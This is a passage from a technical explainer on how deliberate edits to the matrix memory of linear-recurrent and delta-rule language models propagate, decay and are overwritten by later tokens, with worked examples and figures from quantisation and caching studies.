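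The gates can depend on the text in any way, but the rule fails if they depend on the state. Otherwise, it is exact for an edit of any size, apart from rounding errors, because the derivation uses no approximations.

Yao and colleagues prove the same relation on the condition that inputs and gates are identical. The condition fails for most of the model in their application, because they round the states of all the recurrent layers, and errors in lower layers change the inputs of higher ones. Editing a single layer meets the condition automatically, but if someone edits several layers, the relation is exact only for the lowest of them.

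The premises can also be used to test the code. If the edited and unedited runs process the same text after an edit to one head, the states of all lower layers and of the other heads in the same layer should match between runs. In the edited head, every column of the difference between the two states should still be a multiple of d. If any column is not, the code has applied the edit transposed or changed something else as well.

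### Why an LSTM has no such rule

An LSTM keeps two vectors. Irie and Gershman write its update as

cₜ = rₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ  and  sₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where the gates r, i and o and the new content z all depend on the previous output sₜ₋₁ as well as on the current input. Add d to c in one run, and s changes too. At the next token all the gates come out differently, so the model keeps a different share of the old state and writes something different into it. Subtracting the two runs leaves

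δcₜ = r′ₜ ⊙ c′ₜ₋₁ − rₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i′ₜ ⊙ z′ₜ − iₜ ⊙ zₜ

and nothing cancels. The GRU, a simpler gated network, has the same problem, because its gates also read the previous state.

For a very small edit there is an approximate rule. Let h stand for everything the network carries from token to token, and let Jₜ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of hₜ with respect to hₜ₋₁. Then

δhₜ ≈ JₜJₜ₋₁ ⋯ Jₛ₊₁d

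This resembles the rule for the matrix memory, except that each Jacobian depends on the state at which it is computed. A large edit moves the network to states with different Jacobians, which changes how the edit carries through later tokens. The same product of Jacobians appears in backpropagation through time. Its tendency to shrink towards zero is the vanishing gradient problem, which Irie and Gershman give as the reason nobody uses the plain recurrent network in practice.

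A network with a single number as its state shows how far the approximation can go wrong. Let sₜ = tanh(2sₜ₋₁), with the state starting at zero, where it stays unless edited. The Jacobian at zero is 2, so under the approximation every edit doubles at each step. An edit of 0.01 does roughly double for the first few steps, but after ten steps the state is at about 0.96. An edit of 1 brings the state to about 0.96 in one step, and it stays there. In a linear memory, the effects of these two edits would still differ by a factor of a hundred.

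A matrix memory of the Gated DeltaNet or KDA type cannot amplify an edit in this way either. Yao and colleagues show that Mₜ never lengthens a vector if the key has length at most one and the decay and write strength lie between 0 and 1. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) trained variants of Mamba and DeltaNet whose transition matrices can have negative eigenvalues, down to −1. In those models a later token can reverse the sign of an edit but cannot enlarge it.

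### Linearity and addresses are separate properties

The exact rule for how an edit propagates would also hold for a vector state. Irie and Gershman point out that an LSTM's cell update becomes a linear recurrence if its gates and new content depend only on the input. An edit to the cell vector then follows δcₜ = rₜ ⊙ δcₜ₋₁, exactly and at any size. A matrix state adds addressing, so one query can retrieve an edit that another query misses.

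Designers made the recurrence linear so that models could train on many tokens in parallel, and predictable edits are a side effect. A network whose gates depend on the previous state has to process its training text one token at a time.

Three older models show that a model can be linear without having a key-value matrix of the kind described here. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies sequence models by whether the recurrence is linear and whether its coefficients depend on the input. S4, an early state space model, is linear with fixed coefficients, so an edit d to its state becomes Aⁿd after n tokens, whatever the tokens are. Because S4 also reads its state with fixed weights, one can calculate the edit's whole future effect on the layer's output before choosing the text.

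RWKV-4 keeps a running sum of weighted values and a running sum of the weights, and both update linearly with a fixed decay. An edit to the sum of values fades at a known rate, but its effect on the reading also depends on how much later tokens have added to the sum of weights, which is the divisor. Each channel returns only one average, so no query can select the edit.

In the general form that Grazzi and colleagues give for linear recurrent networks, Mamba-1's state is an array with a key vector for writing and a query for reading, much like a matrix memory. But each entry has its own decay, which is not the same as multiplying the state by a matrix from one side. Suppose the edit has 1 in all four entries of a 2 × 2 state, so that d = (1, 1) and u = (1, 1). The queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) both read (1, 1) from it. If the next token multiplies the rows entry by entry by (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5,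 0.9), the first query reads (0.9, 0.5) and the second reads (0.5, 0.9). The edit still evolves exactly linearly, and queries can still select parts of it, but its content is no longer fixed, because different queries now read vectors that point in different directions.

The table gives what each kind of memory does to an edit. All its entries follow from the update equations.

| Memory | The edit after n more tokens | Can a query select it? |
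|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network, LSTM, GRU | no general formula; J ⋯ J d if the edit is very small | no |
| S4 | Aⁿd | no |
| RWKV-4, sum of values | the edit times a fixed decay to the power n | no |
| Mamba-1 | each entry times its own product of decays | yes, but different queries get different contents |
| Linear attention to RWKV-7 | d(uᵀM ⋯ M) | yes |

Some models combine an addressable memory with a nonlinear recurrence. Grazzi and colleagues cite work that made DeltaNet's recurrence nonlinear to improve state tracking, but gave up parallel training. Titans and TTT-MLP replace the matrix with a small multi-layer network, whose weights the model updates by gradient steps as it reads. The delta rule is linear in S because the gradient for a single matrix, (Sk − v)kᵀ, contains S only once. With a memory of the form W₂σ(W₁k), the gradient for W₂ is (W₂σ(W₁k) − v)σ(W₁k)ᵀ, where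 W₂ multiplies a function of W₁. An edit to W₁ therefore changes what the model later writes into W₂. The model's own writes no longer cancel when the unedited run is subtracted from the edited one, and, as with an LSTM, a product of Jacobians describes how the edit travels only if the edit is very small.

### Where the rule changes or stops

The rule describes the matrix and the raw reading Sₜqₜ. Several designs do something more to one or the other.

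In the original linear attention, the divisor of each reading is zₜᵀqₜ, with z for the running sum of transformed keys and q for the transformed query. An edit to S remains in the matrix at full strength, but its effect on the reading is d(uᵀqₜ)/(zₜᵀqₜ), and the divisor grows with every token. All else being equal, the edit counts for a tenth as much after 1,000 tokens as after 100. An editor who wants to imitate a real write has to add u to z as well. If o is the old reading, Z the old divisor and w = uᵀq, the reading then moves by

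w(d − o)/(Z + w)

This is no longer proportional to the edit. However large u becomes, the reading only approaches d, because the output is a weighted average.

In Qwen3.5 the reading passes through a normalisation, an output gate and a projection before it leaves the layer. The gate and projection are the same in both runs and act linearly on the normalised reading. The normalisation rescales each head's reading to a standard size, which compresses large edits. Suppose it rescales to length one, the old reading is (3, 0) and the edit adds (0, 4). The output then goes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the edit gives about (0.35, 0.94), so the added component grows only slightly while the original component shrinks by almost half. Two steering strengths that differ by a factor of two may therefore have nearly the same effect. The matrix still follows the rule, since the normalisation comes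 after the read and doesn't feed back into S.

Some update rules act on the value side. Irie and Gershman list OjaNet, which in the notation used here has the update

Sₜ = (I − ηₜvₜvₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + ηₜvₜkₜᵀ

The transition now multiplies from the left, so an edit d uᵀ keeps its address u while its content d changes. Each later token removes part of d in the direction of that token's value, regardless of its key. The rule remains exact with the sides exchanged. A model with transitions on both sides would change both d and u, but the edit would remain a single pair.

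Free generation breaks the rule altogether. As soon as the edit makes the model choose a different token, the two runs read different texts, and the full difference is

δSₜ = δSₜ₋₁M′ₜ + Sₜ₋₁(M′ₜ − Mₜ) + (W′ₜ − Wₜ)

The last two terms can be large even when the edit is small. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a small edit that changes which one is chosen can alter the text as much as a large edit, and the new token stays in the context after the edit has faded. Text that stays changed for hundreds of tokens therefore doesn't prove that the edit lasted that long. To separate the lasting effect of the edit from the effect of the changed tokens, a researcher can give both runs the same continuation and compare their predictions, or give the unedited model the start of the edited run's text and check whether it continues in the same way.

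### Copies in higher layers

An edit can affect the layers above it even when the text is fixed. Whenever a query retrieves part of the edit, the layer's output changes, so the layers above compute their keys, values and gates from changed inputs. Their states then follow the three-term equation above, with new differences entering at every token. An attention layer above the edit stores changed keys and values, which don't decay. An edit can therefore still affect the model's predictions after it has disappeared from the matrix.

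The best measurement of the contrast between the lowest layer and the others comes from *LinearKV*, a caching study by Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026). They cut long documents into 512-token chunks and ran hybrid models on each chunk separately. They then combined the chunks' states with the linear rule, applying the transition matrices of all later chunks to each state, and compared the result with the state from processing the whole document normally. In the lowest layer, the difference was about 1% of the size of the true state in all three models. That layer's inputs are the tokens themselves, so its keys and gates do not depend on earlier chunks, and the linear rule was as accurate as 16-bit arithmetic and the short convolution allow.

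In higher layers the composed states drifted away from the true ones, because a chunk read in isolation gives those layers different inputs. In OLMo-Hybrid-7B and Qwen3.6-27B, which use Gated DeltaNet, the error stayed smaller than the state. In Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, which uses Mamba-2, it reached about twice the state's size in one layer. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single decay number can only carry such errors forward and add them up, while the delta rule can overwrite some of them. This is plausible but not established, since the comparison covers only one Mamba-2 model and two others. The figures also don't estimate the copies of a typical edit, because leaving out whole chunks of context changes the inputs far more than adding one pair does. They do show that a state correct for its own inputs can be badly wrong when used with the other layers. On Granite, the composed states recovered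 46.6% of the full model's answer quality in one setting, while using only the last chunk's state recovered 86.8%.

Higher layers also hold what they stored before the edit. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent states from another, in which an instruction asked for a different answer language. Transferring the instructed behaviour required the recurrent states of all layers, and those of the lower layers alone were not enough. This is consistent with the upper layers having stored the instruction themselves and new input from below not overwriting it. Keeping a fact out of the higher layers requires changing the write before the layer reads its matrix for that token, because an edit made between tokens comes after the layer's output has passed to the layers above.

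Evidence that particular heads in higher layers read particular writes is weaker. For three of the pairs in the *WriteSAE* dictionary for layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young names a head in another layer as the main reader, with signals 5.2 to 7.5 times the baseline. Two of these heads are in layers 17 and 21, but the third is in layer 5, below the write, so the write cannot affect it while the text is fixed. Its signal probably reflects something both layers take from the same text, and the other two signals could have the same cause.

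The propagation rule allows a better test. At any later token, the edit remaining in the matrix is exactly d uₜᵀ, and the researcher can compute uₜ from the recorded keys and gates. Subtracting d uₜᵀ restores the edited head to its unedited state. If the predictions still differ from the unedited run, the difference comes from the layers above.

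## How decay weakens an edit

Decay shrinks the address u of an edit d uᵀ, either by the same factor in every channel or by a separate factor for each channel. The calculations here don't account for what is removed by delta-rule writes.

### No decay

In plain linear attention, an edit keeps its full strength, but the rest of the matrix keeps growing. If T writes with equal norms point in unrelated directions, the state's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about √T times that of one write. An edit with the same norm as one write is then about 10% of the state's norm after 100 writes and 3% after 1,000. If all the writes pointed the same way, those figures would be 1% and 0.1%.

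Trained models probably lie between these extremes. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SINKSTATE*, recorded the keys, values and queries of three hybrid models on book texts of about 64,000 tokens. In most cases, a single direction accounted for 39 to 74% of the summed squared length of a head's keys, values or queries. All three models have decay, but if the keys of a linear-attention model cluster in the same way, new writes soon outweigh an edit whose address lies along the common direction. They dilute an edit at an unusual address more slowly.

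### One constant per head

In RetNet the edit after n tokens is γⁿD. It has a half-life, the number of tokens after which half of it is left:

n½ = ln 2 / (−ln γ) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − γ)

The fastest head, with γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵, has a half-life of about 22 tokens. The half-life roughly doubles from each head to the next. In a layer with eight heads, the slowest head, with γ = 1 − 2⁻¹², has a half-life of about 2,800 tokens.

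The slowest head also has the largest state, so it isn't automatically the best place for an edit. Suppose again that the model's writes have size one and unrelated directions. After decay, their squared sizes add up to 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, so the state settles at a size of 1/√(1 − γ²). That is about 4 in the fastest head and 45 in the slowest. An edit of size one therefore starts at a quarter of the state's size in the fastest head and only 2% in the slowest.

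| γ | Half-life in tokens | Edit left after 100 tokens | Edit relative to the state, at first | The same after 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2⁻⁵ | 22 | 4% | 25% | 1.0% |
| 1 − 2⁻⁶ | 44 | 21% | 18% | 3.6% |
| 1 − 2⁻⁸ | 177 | 68% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 − 2⁻¹⁰ | 709 | 91% | 4% | 4.0% |
| 1 − 2⁻¹² | 2,839 | 98% | 2% | 2.2% |

The last column is γⁿ√(1 − γ²) with n = 100. Setting its derivative with respect to γ to zero gives γ² = n/(n + 1), which corresponds to a half-life of about 1.4n. So if an edit is no larger than an ordinary write, its effect after n tokens is greatest in a head whose half-life is somewhat longer than n.

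Decay shrinks the edit and the older content by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change. If Sₛ is the state just before the edit D, the state n tokens later is γⁿ(Sₛ + D) plus what the model has written since. Only these new writes reduce the edit's relative weight in the state. In models that normalise each head's reading, decay without new writes would have practically no effect on the output, because the normalisation would scale the reading back up.

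Decay does not undo an erasure either. If an editor removes an association, the difference between the edited and unedited runs fades because the unedited run loses the association too. The edited run regains it only if the text supplies it again.

### Decay that depends on the text

In Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet the factor γⁿ becomes a product of n different numbers, αₛ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ. Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026), in *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization*, give the formula for Qwen3.8-27B:

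αₜ = exp(gₜ), with gₜ = −exp(A) softplus(aₜ + b)

Here A and b are fixed after training, the layer computes aₜ from the current token, and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the fraction of the edit that survives is exp(gₛ₊₁ + … + gₜ).

One token can remove most of an edit. If 99 tokens have α = 0.999 and one has α = 0.01, about 0.9% of the edit is left. Raising the arithmetic mean of these factors, 0.989, to the hundredth power would wrongly give 33%. *DAMP* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore summarises a head by the geometric mean of its decay factors, which gives the correct 0.9%. Kimi-K3, a larger successor of Kimi Linear, keeps g above −5, so a single token always leaves at least 0.7% of what a channel held. In Mamba-2, a token that causes strong decay also writes more strongly, which damages the edit further.

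When predicting an edit's survival from recorded gates, it is better to store g than α, because bfloat16 rounds every α above about 0.998 to 1, which makes half-lives longer than about 350 tokens appear infinite. Small errors in α also have large effects. When Kozyrev and Maiboroda multiplied α by random noise of 0.1%, the error in the state grew from 2.3% at token 256 to 19.7% at token 32,768.

### One decay per key channel

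In gated linear attention, RWKV-5, RWKV-6 and KDA, each key channel has its own decay. The entries of u therefore shrink at different rates, and the address turns towards the channels that decay more slowly.

If u = (0.6, 0.8) and the decay is 0.99 in the first channel and 0.9 in the second, the address after 20 tokens is (0.491, 0.097). A query equal to the original u then retrieves 0.37 d instead of d. The query (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to u and at first retrieved nothing, now retrieves 0.33 d. The edit is weaker and has lost most of its selectivity. With one decay per head, the second query would still retrieve nothing.

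Old content stored under the same key changes in the same way, so within each channel the edit's size relative to the old content stays constant. In a whole reading, this ratio can rise or fall. It rises if a larger fraction of the edit than of the old content is in the channels that decay slowly.

An editor can make an edit last longer by writing it only to slow channels. The smallest edit that changes the reading for the key k by r is r kᵀ, but r uᵀ makes the same immediate change for any address u with uᵀk = 1. For k = (0.6, 0.8), the address u = (1.67, 0) uses only the slow first channel, and 82% of the edit's effect at k remains after 20 tokens, compared with 37% for r kᵀ. However, this edit is 1.67 times as large and causes more collateral change for queries that rely on the first channel.

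### Half-lives in trained models

In *DASC*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated how quickly the heads and channels of three hybrid models forget. They wanted servers to store less of each matrix they keep for reuse, so they needed a measure that doesn't depend on the text. They put one fixed value of aₜ into each gate and computed its decay from the model's weights. Their retention horizon is the number of tokens until 0.1% is left, which is about ten half-lives.

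| Model | Unit | Median decay per token | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (Gated DeltaNet) | head | 0.969 | 22 |
| Kimi-K3 (KDA) | key channel | 0.942 | 12 |
| Kimi Linear (KDA) | key channel | 0.471 | 0.9 |

The median head of Qwen3-Next decays about as fast as RetNet's fastest-decaying head. In Kimi Linear, the median channel loses more than half of an edit at every token. Decay rates also differ widely within a model. In 389 of Kimi Linear's 640 recurrent heads, some channels have half-lives above 1.6 tokens and others below. In Kimi-K3, 98% of heads have channels on both sides of 6.4 tokens. Because channels in the same head decay at different rates, the address of an edit will change direction in most KDA heads.

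These half-lives depend on the fixed gate input, which Yu and colleagues chose by hand for two of the models. The ranking by half-life is more reliable. They compared it with the decay observed on user conversations, and the median rank correlation within a layer was 0.80 for Qwen3-Next, 0.86 for Kimi Linear and 0.90 for Kimi-K3. The slower heads and channels also tended to have larger states, as the RetNet calculation predicts.

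The ranking of heads by half-life is also similar across different kinds of text. Yao and colleagues measured the half-lives of all 2,304 recurrent heads of Qwen3.8-27B on Wikipedia articles, web text and programming problems. The rankings on web text and programming problems had correlations of 0.989 and 0.985 with the ranking on Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues found similar stability across mathematics, code and general prompts. A researcher can therefore find the slow heads once and use the list for other texts, but calculating how well a particular edit survives still requires the gate values from that edit's own text.

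Averages over a layer are much less useful. In five layers of Qwen3.8-27B, Kozyrev and Maiboroda found a mean α of 0.862, which would give a half-life of about five tokens. Yet the mean of 1/(1 − α), which is about 1.4 half-lives for a slow head, ranged from 1,895 to 61,659 tokens across those layers. A few values of α very close to 1 dominate this second mean but hardly affect the mean of α.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the short-lived channels matter for later text. They stored Kimi Linear's states, zeroed every channel with a half-life below 1.6 tokens, which was 64% of the channels in a typical layer, and let the model continue. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the model scored 60.3%, compared with 60.7% with the full states. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen channels gave 56.3% on average. Zeroing the short-lived channels also did less harm than zeroing random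 ones in all the other reasoning comparisons on this model, but the results on Qwen3-Next were mixed. Accuracy is a coarse measure in a hybrid model, since a simple retrieval test hardly changed even when they zeroed every recurrent state. Still, the Kimi Linear results suggest that an edit confined to short-lived channels will have little effect on later text.

### Do small errors build up?

Most measurements of how disturbances fade come from work on quantisation, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. The rounding acts as a small unplanned edit. Two sets of results seem to conflict, because errors stay bounded in one but ruin the model's answers in the other.

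Kozyrev and Maiboroda rounded the weights and activations of Qwen3.8-27B to 4 bits, including those of the recurrent layers, and the model's test scores stayed within the variation between runs. To see why, they replayed five layers for 32,768 tokens alongside an undisturbed copy. The error in the state was 13.0% at token 256 and 12.3% at token 32,768. They describe this as a balance between new errors and forgetting.

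However, a constant percentage error is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems. Most of this error comes from the keys, values and queries, so it enters with the writes. If every write is independently wrong by 10%, the error accumulates and decays along with the state, so it stays near 10% of the state even in a memory with no decay.

Rounding the stored state itself causes more error, because each token adds a new error proportional to the size of the state, which in a slow head is many times larger than a single write. If each rounding adds an error e in an unrelated direction, the total settles at e/√(1 − γ²), or 45e in RetNet's slowest head. If the errors all point the same way, the total approaches e/(1 − γ), or 4,096e in that head. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (Nazari, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding upper bound for varying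 decay.

Rounding the states can do severe damage. Zhang and colleagues found that storing the states of Qwen3.6-35B in 8 bits cut its AIME 2026 score from 85.5% to 18.5%. Yao and colleagues stored the states of Qwen3.8-27B in 6 bits and saw the extra prediction loss per token rise from 0.10 to 2.10 over 6,144 tokens of fixed text. But much depends on how the rounding works. Nazari and colleagues gave each value row its own scale and rounded up or down at random so that the errors averaged out. Their 8-bit states lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on older AIME problems only from 82.3% to 79.5%.

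The slow heads account for much of the damage. Yao and colleagues found that the quarter of heads with the longest half-lives in each layer held 52.5% of the accumulated squared error. When Nazari and colleagues stored all the states of Qwen3.5-9B in 4 bits, the median loss per token rose by 0.825. It rose by only 0.006 when they gave the slowest half of the heads 6 bits and left the others at 4, and by 0.004 when they used 6 bits everywhere. Errors in the fast heads apparently disappear before they do much harm.

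### From rounding noise to deliberate edits

When a head has a single decay number, that number shrinks a rounding error and a deliberate edit by the same factor, so half-lives from quantisation work apply directly to edits.

A one-time error is a better model of an edit than repeated rounding. Kozyrev and Maiboroda disturbed the state once, at token 1,024, by 1% of its size. In the five layers, the disturbance fell to 37% of its initial size after 80 to 1,382 tokens and to 10% after 2,233 to 2,937. It didn't fade at a constant rate. In one layer it fell to 37% after 80 tokens but took 2,239 to reach 10%, which would have taken 184 at a constant rate. This is probably because a layer combines heads with very different half-lives, and what remains after the first few hundred tokens is mostly in the heads that decay slowly.

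Kozyrev and Maiboroda argue that the disturbance faded much faster than decay alone would allow, and they attribute this to the delta rule. Their comparison is loose because it compares the fading of a whole layer with an average of 1/(1 − α) that a few slow heads dominate. Yao and colleagues ran a replay with a proper control, switching off only the delta rule's error correction, and their result supports the same conclusion.

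Random noise is a poor guide to how strongly an edit will affect the output. A typical query of length one picks up only about 1/√128, or 9%, of the size of a random change to a 128 × 128 matrix. A single pair of the same size whose address matches the query changes the output by its full size, about eleven times as much. A model that tolerates a 12% random error in its states may therefore respond strongly to a much smaller edit at the right address. Noise also gives only an average lifetime in models with channel decay, where an edit's lifetime depends on which channels it uses.

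### Choosing the head and the moment

The best head for an edit depends on the edit's size and on how many tokens separate it from the reading that matters. Heads with half-lives much shorter than that distance keep too little of the edit to be useful. If the edit must be as small as an ordinary write, a half-life of about 1.4 times the distance is best. If the edit is a fixed percentage of each head's state, the heads with the longest half-lives keep the most, though the larger edit also disturbs other readings more. In either case, the later query must read from the chosen head, and a long half-life doesn't show that it does.

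The edit should come as late as its purpose allows, after any token with unusually strong decay. If it has to come early and the text is already known, the editor can divide the edit's strength by the fraction that will survive. Over 100 tokens, this hardly changes the strength needed in RetNet's slowest-decaying head, but in the fastest-decaying head the edit would have to start 24 times as strong. Every reading in between that overlaps with the edit's address would then get far too much of it.

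## How later delta-rule writes erase, keep or move an edit

Decay weakens an edit whatever the later text is about, but a delta-rule write removes only the part of the edit that lies along the write's own key. Two edits of the same size in the same head can therefore last for very different lengths of time, depending on which keys come after them. The calculations below leave out decay, which in Gated DeltaNet only multiplies each result by the decay factor.

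### What a single write leaves

Suppose an edit has added d uᵀ to the matrix, with u of length one, and the next token writes at the unit key k with strength β. The old state is multiplied by I − βkkᵀ, so the edit becomes d u′ᵀ with

u′ = u − β(kᵀu)k

The value that the token writes doesn't appear in this formula. Only its key and its write strength affect the edit.

Let c be the overlap kᵀu. After the later write, a query at the original address u retrieves (1 − βc²)d from the edit instead of d. A write at the same key (c = 1) leaves 1 − β of the edit, while one at an orthogonal key (c = 0) leaves all of it. With c = 0.6 and β = 1, 64% remains.

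A partial overlap also rotates the address. In the earlier example with u = (1, 0), k = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1, the new address without decay is (0.64, −0.48). Its length has fallen from 1 to 0.8, and the query k now retrieves nothing from the edit.

Repeating that write does not weaken the edit further, because the new address is already orthogonal to k. With a smaller β, n writes at k leave a fraction 1 − c²(1 − (1 − β)ⁿ) of the edit's effect at the original address, which never falls below 1 − c². If a text repeated one sentence a hundred times and that sentence's key overlapped with the edit by 0.6, at least 64% of the effect would remain.

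Writes at several different keys can erase much more of an edit. The keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both overlap with u by 0.6, and one write at each with β = 1 leaves only 18% at the original address. Either write alone would leave 64%, and multiplying 64% by 64% would predict 41%. Less survives because the first write turns the address towards the second key. An editor therefore has to multiply the matrices to predict what survives several writes.

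Additive models don't remove the old value when they write a new one, so a later read returns the sum of the edit and the new value. Suppose an edit sets the reading at k to (−1, 0), and a later token writes (0, 1) under the same key. Linear attention then returns (−1, 1), while DeltaNet returns (0, 1) at β = 1 and (−0.5, 0.5) at β = 0.5. In RetNet or Mamba-2, an edit that later text contradicts still affects the reading until it decays.

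### How completely models overwrite

How much of an old value survives a rewrite depends on the write strength β and on how closely the new key matches the old one. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, tested the effect of the key match in a simulation without a language model. Each trial wrote an old value and then a new one into an empty 128-dimensional memory with β = 1, using a noisy copy of the same key for each write. Hu then read the memory with the clean key and computed a margin, which is the reading's cosine similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. A margin of 1 means complete replacement, and 0 means the reading is equally similar to both values.

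| Noise per key entry | Typical overlap of the two noisy keys | Old value returned, relative to the new | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.949 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 24% | 0.738 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.384 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 84% | 0.128 |

The margins are Hu's averages over 1,000 trials, and the two middle columns follow from the set-up. Noise of 0.20 applies to each of the key's 128 entries, so the noise vector is more than twice as long as the key itself. If the noisy keys have overlap c, the reading is proportional to (1 − c)v_old + v_new, which closely matches the measured margins. The additive rule's margin stayed within 0.001 of zero throughout. A delta rule that replaces values perfectly in theory can thus leave most of an old value in place when the model gives two mentions of the same thing rather different keys.

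*Kalman Delta Networks* (Bui, Huang and Ying, 2026) provides evidence on write strength from a trained language model. It introduces delta-rule models that keep a running estimate of how uncertain each part of the memory is and write more strongly where uncertainty is high. It defines effective write strength as how much of the gap between the current reading and the new value a write closes at its own key, expressed as a fraction. In the plain delta rule with unit-length keys, this fraction is β.

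Bui and colleagues measured write strength in models with 750 million parameters, at four settings of a number that controls how much past writes protect an association. After training on 50 billion tokens, the averages were 0.943, 0.891, 0.826 and 0.805, from the weakest protection to the strongest. At these strengths, a write at exactly the address of an edit would leave 6% to 20% of the edit on average. Before training, the averages ranged from 0.842 to 0.580, so training raised the write strength in every setting.

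These averages cover all layers, heads and tokens, and many individual writes may still be weak. They also come from a design that computes write strength from uncertainty, whereas Gated DeltaNet and KDA compute it from the current token.

Editing S does not reset the tracked uncertainty, because the layer computes it only from keys and gates. An edit therefore gets whatever protection the old association had built up against later writes. In the exact form of the method, with no drift and an initial uncertainty equal to the noise in the values, successive writes at one key have strengths 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so an edit made after three such writes would lose only a fifth of its effect to the next one. In practice the protection seems limited. When Bui and colleagues changed only the protection setting in models they had already trained, the average write strength fell from 0.886 to 0.857.

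Hu's other experiments used trained language models with test-time-training (TTT) layers, which treat the memory as a small model and train it while reading. TTT-Linear keeps a matrix and takes gradient steps on a squared error, much like the delta rule, but it normalises the memory's prediction before comparing it with the target, which weakens the correction. A normalised prediction has a fixed length, so a gradient step can hardly shrink it unless training has given the channels unequal gains or added an offset. In three trained models, the prediction's part of the gradient averaged 25 to 32% of the size of the whole gradient.

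Hu then removed that part while two TTT-Linear models read about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Change to the memory updates | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction part removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Removed, remaining update rescaled to its old size | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| All updates stopped | 54.18 | 50.56 |

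The models depend heavily on their memory, but removing the explicit correction worsened their performance by only about 3%. Overwriting may still matter, because the remaining update still depends on what the memory holds, and a novel read in separate windows of 2,048 tokens may rarely require a model to replace one fact with another. Removing the correction generally did more harm later in a window, as expected if uncorrected content builds up, though Hu's test can't confirm that cause.

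The steps in these models were also small. The typical step in a layer, multiplied by the squared length of the key, was between about 0.001 and 0.04. Under the plain delta rule, three rewrites at a strength of 0.5 leave an eighth of an old value, but at 0.01 the same reduction takes about 207 rewrites. These figures don't carry over directly to TTT-Linear because of the normalisation. It also makes the update nonlinear in the stored matrix, so the exact rule for how later writes change an edit doesn't hold there.

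None of these experiments edits an association in a trained delta-rule language model, lets the text rewrite it and measures what is left.

### Erosion by unrelated tokens

Unrelated later text also shrinks an edit, because almost every key overlaps slightly with the edit's address. For random keys in d dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/d, and each write reduces the edit's squared length by an average share of β(2 − β)/d. With 128 dimensions and β = 0.5, this is 0.59% per token, so the squared length halves in about 118 tokens. The edit then has about 71% of its original length, but the original query retrieves only about 63% of the value the edit added, because the address has also rotated. At β = 1, the squared length halves in 88 tokens.

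Real keys are not random, so an edit can last for more or less time than these figures imply. Measurements by Jiang and colleagues suggest that half of the squared length of a head's keys often lies along one direction. In that case, at β = 0.5, the next token erases on average more than a third of the squared length of an edit along that direction. An edit at right angles to it initially shrinks about half as fast as it would with random keys. Edits at unusual keys therefore last longer, but this doesn't help if the later query also lies along the common direction.

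Keys also depend on the subject of the text. If an edit concerns Anna, the tokens most likely to write near its address are later mentions of Anna, which is also where the researcher wants the edit to act. The edit may last through a long digression almost unchanged and then be erased by the first sentence that returns to Anna.

In the replay by Yao and colleagues, rounding noise spread over many addresses did far more damage once they had switched off the delta correction. This remains the best evidence for gradual erosion in a trained language model, but an edit at a single address could fare much better or worse.

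### When the text restates the original fact

Suppose the memory holds Rome as Anna's city, with the value v, and an editor changes it to Oslo, with the value v′. If the text later says again that she lives in Rome, and the model writes this under the same key, the reading becomes

(1 − β)v′ + βv

At β = 0.9, the reading is 90% Rome. Choosing a different address u for the edit doesn't help when the query equals the write key k, because kᵀu′ = (1 − β)kᵀu for every u. With a stronger edit, the part that survives grows only in proportion to the edit's strength, and other readings are distorted until the restatement.

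If the later question reads with a query q that differs from k, an edit can survive the restatement in full. The editor uses only the part of q at right angles to k, which writes at k don't change. If q and k overlap by 0.6, this edit has to be 1.25 times as large as the ordinary one to have the same effect at q. But 60% of the restated value also reaches q, so the reading mixes it with the edit.

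The editor can also change the later write, either by setting its β to zero or by giving it the value v′ so that the restatement reinforces the edit. Both require knowing which tokens carry the restatement in that head.

Hybrid models can restore the old fact even if the prompt doesn't repeat it. The attention layers still hold "Rome" from the original text, so the model may generate it, and the delta rule then writes "Rome" back into the matrix when the model processes its own output. If an edit works for one sentence and fails in the next, checking the text generated in between may reveal the cause.

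The text may also state the edited value, for example that Anna lives in Oslo. Both the edited and the unedited run then store Oslo, and the difference between their matrices shrinks by the same factor 1 − β, even though the memory returns the value the editor wanted.

### Write strengths above 1

The variants that Grazzi and colleagues trained allow β up to 2, so writing to the same key again can reverse an edit. The factor 1 − β is −0.5 at β = 1.5 and −1 at β = 2. At β = 2, an edit that pushed the reading towards Oslo now pushes it away just as strongly. *Gated DeltaNet-2* has a similar option that doubles the range of the erase gate and leaves the write gate between 0 and 1.

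For other keys, the effect at the original address changes sign only if βc² exceeds 1, which at β = 2 requires an overlap above 0.71. A less similar key mostly moves the edit. For example, if u = (1, 0) and k = (0.6, 0.8), a write at β = 2 changes the address to (0.28, −0.96), which still has length one. The original query now retrieves only 28% of d, but a query along the new address would retrieve all of it, so the write has erased none of the edit.

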